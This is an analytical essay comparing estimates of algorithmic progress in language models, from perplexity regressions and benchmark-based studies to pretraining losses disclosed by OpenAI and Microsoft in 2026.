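In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) argues that researchers made few important changes to model designs between 2022 and 2024 and mostly scaled up existing ones. He objects to calling all progress not explained by compute "algorithmic progress", because the name hides the contribution of data.

The regression that Ho and colleagues fitted can't settle this, for a reason that is easiest to see in its data term. Suppose that better text makes each token worth q times as much as before, and better methods get u times as much from each token. The data term then becomes:

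B / (q × u × D)^β

Only the product q × u affects the loss, so doubling the quality of the text has the same effect as doubling the quality of the methods. The regression uses only the loss, the model's size, the number of tokens and the date, so it can't separate q from u. Separating them requires training models with old methods on new text and with new methods on old text. Developers rarely publish such models, because they normally upgrade text and methods together.

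A further problem is that the estimated gain depends on whether D includes repeated tokens. Karpathy reached the smallest GPT-2's HellaSwag score with fewer than 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, whereas Gundlach estimates that the original processed about 100 billion. Those 100 billion were probably around ten passes through the same 10 billion. If D counts every token processed, better text gave about a tenfold gain. Ho and colleagues count only distinct tokens in their main analysis, and by that count the two models used about the same amount of data, so there was no gain.

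Gundlach takes this as evidence that how developers use text matters more than the text itself. OpenAI could have saved much of that compute in 2019 by collecting more web pages of the same quality and training on each page only once. He guesses that better text alone, with the amount held fixed, accounted for a factor of 2 to 4 over the period. Patel and Han's 12-fold estimate is much higher, but it covers a different set of tests and a slightly longer period.

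The NanoGPT speedrun offers a clear example of making better use of the same data. FineWeb documents can run to 70,000 tokens, and each training step processes 262,144, so one long document could supply about a quarter of a step. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contestants now give each GPU the first 2,048 tokens of at least 16 different documents. The dataset is the same, but each step draws on more varied text and gives a less noisy signal. Whether this counts as progress in data or in algorithms depends on how the terms are defined.

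Some of the historical models trained only on the benchmark's own training set, so their training text is fixed. Ho and colleagues don't report a halving time for those models alone. Such an estimate would separate the two causes better than their current one, but few of those models are large, and techniques for training repeatedly on WikiText-103's 103 million tokens may help little when training on trillions.

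## Estimates based on benchmark scores instead of perplexity

Many developers of large models now publish benchmark scores instead of comparable losses, so researchers can't use perplexity to track progress much beyond 2023. Benchmarks also measure what users want, such as correct answers and working code, more directly than perplexity on Wikipedia text does. Several groups have therefore estimated algorithmic progress from benchmark scores. Their central estimates range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year, partly because the groups measured different things.

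The compute saving measured with a benchmark depends heavily on the target score. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, which discusses image classifiers, explains why. An old method can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, so a new method appears to save little. If the target is hard, the old method might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, and better methods then seem to explain nearly all of the improvement. Benchmarks also stop being useful within a few years, once most models score close to 100% and their scores no longer distinguish them.

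### Joining 38 benchmarks into one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, addresses this problem by combining many benchmarks. GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, so neither benchmark can rank all four models. But other models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, and their scores make it possible to put all the models and benchmarks on one scale.

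The equation for a model's score on a benchmark is:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, and σ(0) = 0.5, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho's team set both by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1.

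Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2.0 and an α of 2. GPT-4, with an estimated capability of 1.60, should score σ(−0.8), or 31%. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has a capability of 2.65 and should score σ(1.3), or 79%.

The team fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't force capability to rise over time. Even so, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

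A single number can't capture everything about a model. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Developers may also tune their models for well-known tests. To check for this, the team estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks that large developers report and from benchmarks that they don't. The estimates from reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equal to two or three months of progress at the frontier, but the difference was not statistically significant.

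### From capability to compute

The next step relates capability to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and training text. To estimate k separately from improvements in methods, the team used families of models, each trained by one developer with the same recipe at different sizes. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168.

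With k fixed, the equation gives b for every model whose training compute is known. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about 6 each year (e^(0.297/0.168)), halving every 4.7 months.

For example, suppose a model with GPT-4's capability of 1.60 took 10^25 FLOP to train. Doubling the compute would raise its capability by 0.168 × ln 2, or 0.116 units. A year of better methods raises capability by 0.297 units, as much as 2.55 doublings of compute would. A developer could therefore reach 1.60 a year later with about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

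The 6-fold rate is much less certain than it looks. The Llama 2 models alone give a k of 0.20 and a 4-fold yearly gain, while the Llama 3.1 models give a k of 0.12 and a 20-fold yearly gain. A lower k raises the estimate, just as a smaller effect of compute on loss shortens the perplexity-based halving time. The published range of 1 to 50 runs from the bottom of the Llama 2 interval to the top of the Llama 3.1 interval. Ho's team was suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

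Other ways of estimating k give different answers. Fitting a line through all models with known compute, ignoring their dates, gives a k of 0.22 and a gain of 2.7-fold a year. That k is probably too high, because models with more compute also tend to be newer and use better methods. A regression on both compute and date gives a gain of 20-fold a year, which implies a k of about 0.12. But compute and date rose together, so this regression has trouble separating their effects, as the perplexity regression did. The data support a gain of several-fold a year, but whether the estimate is closer to 3-fold or 20-fold depends mostly on the choice of k.

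### Catching up with an existing model

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher estimate. Scher estimated what he calls catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a model falls after that model is first built. Progress at the frontier, by contrast, is how much new methods can improve the best models at a given amount of compute. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing what old training methods would achieve with modern amounts of compute, whereas measuring catch-up progress requires only benchmark scores, release dates and estimates of training compute.

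For capability, Scher used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. His procedure was:

1. Choose a score, such as 20, and find the first model that reached it.
2. Keep each later model that reached it with less training compute than any model before.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of these models' compute against their release dates. Its slope is the yearly rate.
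4. Repeat for scores of 5, 10, 15 and so on, and combine the slopes.

Based on eight models released between March 2023 and July 2025, the training compute needed to reach a score of 20 fell 8.6-fold a year. For a score of 25, the estimate from seven models is 210-fold a year. The median over the twelve scores with a usable slope is 16-fold, a halving time of three months. Scher also calculated an average, using weights he chose by judgement, of 57-fold (which he rounds to 60), a halving time of two months.

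The 57-fold average depends heavily on the score of 45, where the estimated fall in required compute is 30,000-fold a year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach 45, in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less estimated compute, and Scher accepts that methods did not improve tenfold in that week. The median is a better summary of his data than the weighted average, because leaving out this one score hardly changes the median but lowers the average to about 25-fold.

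A commenter argued that Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, both of which used a lot of compute for what they could do, were driving the results. Scher removed them and got a median of 16 and an average of 44, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The commenter also objected that the method can't detect a decline in efficiency, because it keeps only models that used less compute than their predecessors, and this objection still holds. The method also favours models whose compute has been underestimated. An early version of the analysis gave 200-fold a year because of wrong estimates for a couple of models.

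Taking other evidence into account, Scher expects 20-fold progress a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Scher and the commenter disagreed little in practice. Scher guessed that a year later, the most efficient model would need a twentieth as much compute to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and the commenter guessed about a thirteenth. The commenter still thought this measure would overstate real catch-up progress.

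### Teachers and longer answers

Catching up takes little compute partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. Suppose a company trains a large model with 10^25 FLOP, then uses it to train a small model that scores the same with 10^24 FLOP. By Scher's method this is a tenfold gain. But training the small model this way requires training the large one first, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the large model alone.

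Distillation can greatly reduce training compute. In a February 2026 post for Epoch AI, Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took only 3% as much compute to train. But distilling an existing model doesn't help in the same way when a developer is trying to surpass every existing model.

Scher thinks distilled models belong in the estimate, because developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones. That is reasonable for predicting how soon many more groups will be able to build something as capable as today's best model, but less so for predicting how fast the best models will improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* left known distilled models out of its main estimate, and putting them back changed the yearly gain only from 6-fold to 5-fold. The effect of distillation could still be larger than this, since developers often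 don't disclose it and some models in the main estimate may also be distilled.

Reasoning models raise a similar problem. Scher scored them at their highest reasoning setting, which produces the longest answers. He checked his estimate by comparing two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train and scored higher. It cost about the same per token but wrote many more tokens, so it was more expensive to use, and some of the compute saved in training went to answering questions instead.

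Scher doesn't consider this a major problem, because he is mainly interested in dangerous capabilities, and using a model for a harmful task often costs little. He cites a study in which models developed working cyber-attacks for about $24 each. For ordinary commercial work, the cost of running the model matters much more.

Catch-up progress probably looks too fast for three other reasons. Developers of newer models have had longer to tune them for the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training text over time. The index also gives a lot of weight to recent skills such as using software tools, which hardly anybody trained models for in 2023. An old model can therefore score poorly because its developers had other aims, rather than because their methods were worse.

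### Progress inferred from prices

Prices offer a way to include the cost of long answers. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how quickly the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token that any provider charged at the time. They then fitted this equation:

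ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Here t is time in years, and the logit is ln(score/(1 − score)), which stretches differences between scores near 0% and 100%. If β₂ is −1.67, for example, the price of a given score falls by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, each year.

They fitted it mainly to models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and performance. Prices fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 11.7-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems.

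Part of that fall came from stronger competition and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can download and offer, so that profit margins should be thin. The rates dropped to 4.6-fold and 4.7-fold. They then divided by 1.43 for cheaper hardware, which left 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold, with 90% intervals of 1.5 to 6.8 and 1.4 to 7.9. They describe this remainder, about 3-fold a year, as algorithmic progress. (The 1.43 assumes that hardware costs fall by 30% a year. The title of the source they cite says that performance per dollar improves by around 30%, which would make the divisor 1.3 and the results 3.5 and 3.6.)

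The choice of models matters more than the hardware adjustment. With all open-weight models included, the hardware-adjusted rate on the science questions was 0.85-fold, or slightly negative progress, with an interval of 0.43 to 1.7. The paper suggests that many developers were aiming for speed or other abilities. That is plausible, but keeping only models that were better or cheaper than earlier ones also tends to select for improvement. The target score made a large difference too. Before any hardware adjustment, prices for the science questions fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

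Even a perfect estimate of this kind would measure progress in running models, which can differ from progress in training them. A model with 5 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens takes the same compute to train as one with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, but only about half as much to run. If developers switch to smaller models trained for longer, prices can fall even if training takes no less compute.

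Raw prices per token are a worse guide. Scher cites an Epoch AI analysis in which prices fell 9-fold, 40-fold and 900-fold a year at three levels of capability. These figures don't account for newer models' longer answers, and some of the data come from the first years of a new market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

### Capability per parameter

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured progress by model size. They define a model's capability density as:

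density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its benchmark performance. To find this number, the paper fits a scaling law for the loss on benchmark answers, using a series of small reference models trained for this purpose. It then uses larger public models to relate this loss to benchmark scores. A model's density is its effective parameter count divided by its actual parameter count, so a model with 2 billion parameters that performs as well as a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 3.

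They applied this to 29 open models and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The record density doubled about every 3.3 months, a 12-fold increase per year. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released four months after Mistral-7B, roughly matched its performance with 35% as many parameters.

This 12-fold gain isn't a saving in training compute, because Xiao and colleagues calculate effective parameters for a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens, regardless of how many tokens the tested model was trained on. A developer can therefore raise a small model's density just by training it on 10 trillion tokens instead of 1 trillion, which takes ten times the compute.

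The trend also seems to depend on what the benchmarks test. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested the factual knowledge of 100 open-weight models released since September 2023. A model with ten times the parameters scored about 15 percentage points higher, which is about 4.5 points per doubling. If density doubled every 3.5 months, as a later version of the densing law claims, models of a fixed size should have improved by 1.3 points a month. They improved by 0.13 points a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper's explanation is that developers have found better ways to teach small models language and procedures, such as how to solve equations, but the number of facts a model can store still depends on its size.

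### Similar rates for different quantities

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the close match between the perplexity estimate, Dario Amodei's guess and the price-based rate is misleading, since the numbers describe "three totally different stories". The essay disputes the perplexity estimate and Amodei's guess, but accepts the price-based rate and attributes most of it to distillation. As the largest models improve, so do the small models trained on their output, which can then reach scores that used to require a much larger model.

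The essay is right to separate training costs from running costs. Its claim about distillation is more speculative, because the essay gives no measurement of how much distillation contributed. Xiao and colleagues found that common distillation and pruning methods usually produce models with a lower density than the original. This finding doesn't refute the claim, because a distilled model can be less dense than its teacher and still be cheaper than any earlier model with the same score.

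*The Price of Progress* contains a smaller example of misleading agreement. Gundlach and colleagues support the 3-fold yearly rate with a study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, which found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency between 2023 and 2025. If that is the total gain over two years, the yearly rate is only about 1.8-fold. Elsewhere they compare the same study with their lowest rate, 1.7-fold a year, which is much more consistent with a two-year total.

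In his Epoch AI post, Ho raised his best guess to 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, after allowing for all training compute, including reasoning training. He had doubts because a steady 10-fold rate would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two designs don't look that different. He thinks better training text explains much of the gain, and says progress may have been slower before reasoning training became common.

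| Source | Yearly factor | Halving time (months) | Outcome measured | Period | What is mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 | 8 | Training compute for a fixed perplexity | 2012–2023 | Better training text, growing gains from the transformer |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 (1 to 50) | 4.7 | Training compute for a fixed capability on 38 benchmarks | Up to 2025 | Better text, some reasoning training, undisclosed distillation |
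| MIRI, median | 16 | 3.0 | Training compute to match an existing model | 2023–2025 | Distillation, longer answers, tuning for benchmarks |
| MIRI, weighted average | 57 | 2.1 | The same | 2023–2025 | The same, plus a few extreme slopes |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) | 7.1 | Price of a fixed score on science questions, adjusted for hardware | 2024–2025 | Smaller models, distillation, better software for running models |
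| Xiao and colleagues | 12 | 3.3 | Parameters for fixed benchmark performance | 2023–2024 | Longer training, better text |
| *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* | no clear gain | none | Factual knowledge at a fixed number of parameters | 2023–2026 | Factual recall only |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 10 (2 to 50) | 3.6 | Training compute for a fixed capability, including reasoning training | Recent years | Personal judgement |

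The estimates are also not fully independent. Ho led two of the studies and made the guess in the last row. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and Scher's analysis rely on Epoch AI's figures for training compute, so an error in those figures could affect both.

Which of these rates matters depends on the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) asks whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up progress without more chips or human researchers. In its economic model, this depends on how much research a fixed stock of chips can do by running trained models, so a saving in training compute alone wouldn't be enough. Using rates of efficiency progress from the literature, Tadepalli found self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the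 fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and knowing the true rate would remove more of the uncertainty about the outcome than knowing all the model's other inputs together.

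## Pretraining loss reported by frontier laboratories

Frontier laboratories measure the loss of their pretrained models constantly, but for years they published almost none of the results. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, that graphed the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on one private test set. Within a day, Microsoft reported its own results on the same set.

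Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He did not set a first limit or a date (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*).

### OpenAI's series

The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on those numbers most. His text gives approximate values for three models, and Microsoft's results add two more:

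| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Microsoft's MAI-1 Base | 0.878 | 2.4 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI model that began producing major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 2.1 |

The last column assumes that the losses are in nats. Code is much easier to predict than prose because much of it is repeated names, brackets and standard phrases. All five losses are far below 1.7 nats, the irreducible loss in the published Chinchilla formula, so the formula can't convert them into compute.

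Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, says the graph shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a lower loss than its neighbours, and GPT-5.5 later roughly matched it. The loss started to fall again with GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2's loss is far below GPT-5.2's, and an internal model's is lower still. The loss fell by 0.15 nats from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, mostly in 2026. This is nearly twice the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

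One reason for the flat stretch is that OpenAI stopped increasing pretraining compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. The article attributes this to a shortage of chips, since a run of 10^27 FLOP would have tied up around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, and to researchers finding more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

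Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation, although AI made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models. He doesn't say how much research and compute each contributed, and measuring algorithmic progress requires separating the two.

He also thinks that AI could produce many pretraining advances in quick succession as soon as 2027. He bases this on mathematics, where OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when the model at 0.76 suddenly began to solve important ones. He concedes that deep learning research depends more on experiments than mathematics does. Large experiments take time and compute however good the ideas are, so the analogy is better evidence that ideas will come faster than that loss will fall as suddenly.

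### Why the series gives no halving time

A flat loss curve is consistent with rapid algorithmic progress. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every eight months during the 33 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. By the end, OpenAI could have reached GPT-4's loss with about a seventeenth of the compute. If it used the whole saving to reduce training compute, the curve would be flat. It would also be flat if methods had not improved and both models had used the same compute.

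The fall in 2026 is ambiguous for the opposite reason, since larger training runs and better methods both lower the loss. A hypothetical example shows how much it would help if OpenAI disclosed its compute. Suppose that a laboratory's loss on a test of this kind falls from 0.90 to 0.80 nats in one year, and that the removable part of the loss shrinks with compute as in the published Chinchilla fit, with an exponent of −0.154. (That exponent comes from web text, so it may be wrong for code.)

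| Irreducible loss (nats) | Extra compute the old method would need | Gain if both models used the same compute | Gain if the new model used 5 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 times | 3.3 (halving time 7 months) | 0.65 (methods got worse) |
| 0.5 | 6.5 times | 6.5 (4.4 months) | 1.3 (32 months) |
| 0.7 | 90 times | 90 (1.8 months) | 18 (2.9 months) |

The two losses alone are consistent with any cell in the last two columns. If compute were also disclosed, readers would know which column to use, but they would still have to guess the irreducible loss. Pachocki says that OpenAI doesn't know it either. He expects progress on perplexity to appear slower as models approach the irreducible loss, while each small gain corresponds to a larger increase in intelligence.

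A laboratory could get around most of this by publishing the losses of a few smaller models trained with the old recipe. These would show directly how much the old recipe gains from extra compute, at least within the range tested. Two models with the same loss would be even more useful, because comparing them wouldn't depend on the floor. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 seem to be such a pair. If OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.5 took a quarter of the compute and that the two runs were 14 months apart, the gain would be fourfold and the halving time seven months.

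### Microsoft's models on the same test

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reported the score of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base with OpenAI's permission. In a statement reprinted by Mowshowitz, he puts it "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol and says the numbers are directly comparable because both models use the same tokenizer. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports the score of 0.878 for the older MAI-1 Base.

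Few other laboratories could do the same, since they use different tokenizers and don't have OpenAI's code. Suleyman therefore suggests they might use other test sets and report bits per byte, which measures loss per byte of text instead of per token. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* had already compared the company's base model with others in bits per byte on held-out code, question answering, science and mathematics.

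Microsoft has also published enough to roughly estimate training compute. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, presumably the one Suleyman calls MAI-1 Base, that uses 34.7 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33.55 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Its successor was trained on 16,000 GB200 chips for 38 days, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). If the chips ran at 20 to 40% of their ordinary peak for 16-bit arithmetic, the run took between 2.6 and 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about four to eight times as much as the earlier model.

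The loss fell by 0.059 nats between the two models. With the same exponent as before and an irreducible loss of 0.5, the older method would have needed only three times the compute to match that, so the larger training run more than accounts for the improvement. With an irreducible loss of 0.7, it would have needed 14 times the compute, which would mean that better methods reduced the compute needed by a factor of roughly 2 to 4. So even though the losses are known and the compute is approximately known, this pair of models doesn't show whether Microsoft's methods improved. The older model was also trained on nearly 1,000 tokens per active parameter because Microsoft wanted it to be cheap to run, so judging its methods by total compute understates their quality.

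Suleyman made a stronger claim about efficiency in October. He told employees that Microsoft had a better base model than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had used a quarter of the compute, according to a Business Insider report summarised in Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. If the two models have the same loss, Microsoft's compute-equivalent gain over OpenAI is 4, whatever the irreducible loss is. With an eight-month halving time, that equals sixteen months of progress.

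Some of the gap may reflect the later date of Microsoft's run. Microsoft trained MAI-2 Base in August and September, but Exame mentions that the company's chief executive was already comparing its products with GPT-5.6 in July. The rest of the gap would be a difference between laboratories at about the same time, which is the subject of Whitfill's argument about selection bias.

Nobody outside the two companies has verified the claim, and "the same ballpark" is imprecise. At this level, a loss difference of only 0.01 nats corresponds to about 23% more compute if the irreducible loss is 0.5, and 77% more if it is 0.7.

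### Could the shape of the curve be misleading?

The most specific concern, which Mowshowitz notes, is that the graph may not correct for a change of tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. If o200k splits code into 3% fewer tokens, for example, a model that predicts the text as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.94 per token instead of 0.91, and the flat stretch would conceal some improvement. If o200k splits code into more tokens, the graph would overstate improvement. But the switch happened well before 2026, so it can't explain the steep fall.

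Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible, and adds that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small. A small test set matters less for comparing models than for measuring any one of them, because an unusually easy or hard sample affects every model's score. It matters more if the sample is unrepresentative in a way that favours newer models.

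That could easily happen with code. If OpenAI added more code to its training text in 2026, or code more like its own, the loss on this set would fall faster than the loss on general text. The same thing happened on WikiText when developers added Wikipedia to their training data. Pachocki accepts a version of this point for the oldest models. He says GPT-2 and GPT-3's ability to predict code is a poor proxy for their general capabilities because of what they trained on, and he thinks comparing them with modern models on general text would still be informative. OpenAI could test Ord's concern by publishing the same curve for a second held-out text, in bits per byte. Microsoft's two results show that another laboratory's larger and newer model also scores better on this test, but they can't confirm the timing of OpenAI's gains.

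Perplexity also does not capture much of what improves finished products. Reasoning step by step before answering greatly improves a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. Apart from the greater size of GPT-4.5, Mowshowitz attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to reasoning and other training after pretraining. This is one reason estimates based on capabilities can show rapid progress in years when pretraining loss hardly changed.

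Mowshowitz also questions how much the fall in loss had to do with the mathematical breakthroughs, since everything about the models was improving at the same time. Pachocki himself says that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. The series therefore shows which abilities appeared at a handful of loss values, but it can't yet be used to predict which will appear next.

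Microsoft's practice supports Pachocki's view that loss is a good measure of pretraining itself. Microsoft AI used nearly 40 private tests of loss to guide development of its base model, and gave the tests of code half the total weight. On tests that require a written answer, a model can lose marks for trivial reasons. For example, MATH, a set of competition problems, requires the final answer in a particular format, and one programming test mixes two conventions for marking the end of a line. Measuring loss also takes much less compute, because the model doesn't have to write anything.

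### The gains that laboratories claim

The best-known estimate of yearly progress from inside a laboratory is still Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold, which also counts better use of hardware. At that rate, OpenAI could have matched GPT-4's loss with 1/45 of the compute by the time of GPT-5.2. OpenAI's series can't confirm or refute the guess, because nobody outside the company knows how much compute either model used.

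Anthropic has not released a comparable series for its own models. METR published a redacted report on the company in autumn 2026. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that the full version contains the equivalent scores, though he says he has no private information. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores, but noted that doing so before 14 December could be risky for Anthropic, which had recently sold shares to the public and was in a legally restricted "quiet period" until then.

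Microsoft AI fits a scaling law to a series of models trained with its current recipe, and uses it to calculate the compute-equivalent gain (which it calls the efficiency gain) of each proposed change. It repeats this at several scales because, in its experience, the benefits of new designs and datasets often shrink as compute increases.

In one example, the team increased the number of experts in its mixture-of-experts layers while using eight of them for every token:

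| Test text | Gain from 512 experts instead of 256 | Gain from 1,024 experts instead of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| Mathematics | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| Multilingual | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| Weighted average | 1.19 | 1.35 |

The weighted gain from 512 experts is about the size of the gains that Amodei says are most common. The differences between rows are a reason for caution about OpenAI's series, because a laboratory that measures its progress on code may report a faster rate than it would on other text.

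Whether gains are measured in operations or training time can also change which design looks better. In another experiment, the team put a mixture-of-experts layer in every block, including an expert that every token used, instead of alternating these layers with ordinary ones. The gain was 1.03 measured in operations but 0.82 measured in training time on Microsoft's systems, so the team kept the alternating design. Under the definition used for algorithmic progress, the rejected design was a small improvement.

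Microsoft also claims that MAI-2 Base is 4 to 12 times as efficient in pretraining as DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, measured in FLOP, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*. Suleyman gave employees only the upper figure, "12 times less computation", though Mint notes that he didn't say which DeepSeek model he meant. The range may be wide because Microsoft used different test texts, as in the experiment with experts. The comparison doesn't give a yearly rate of progress, because it is between two companies' models. To get a yearly rate, Microsoft would have to compare its new recipe with its own from a year earlier, which its method for testing design changes would allow.
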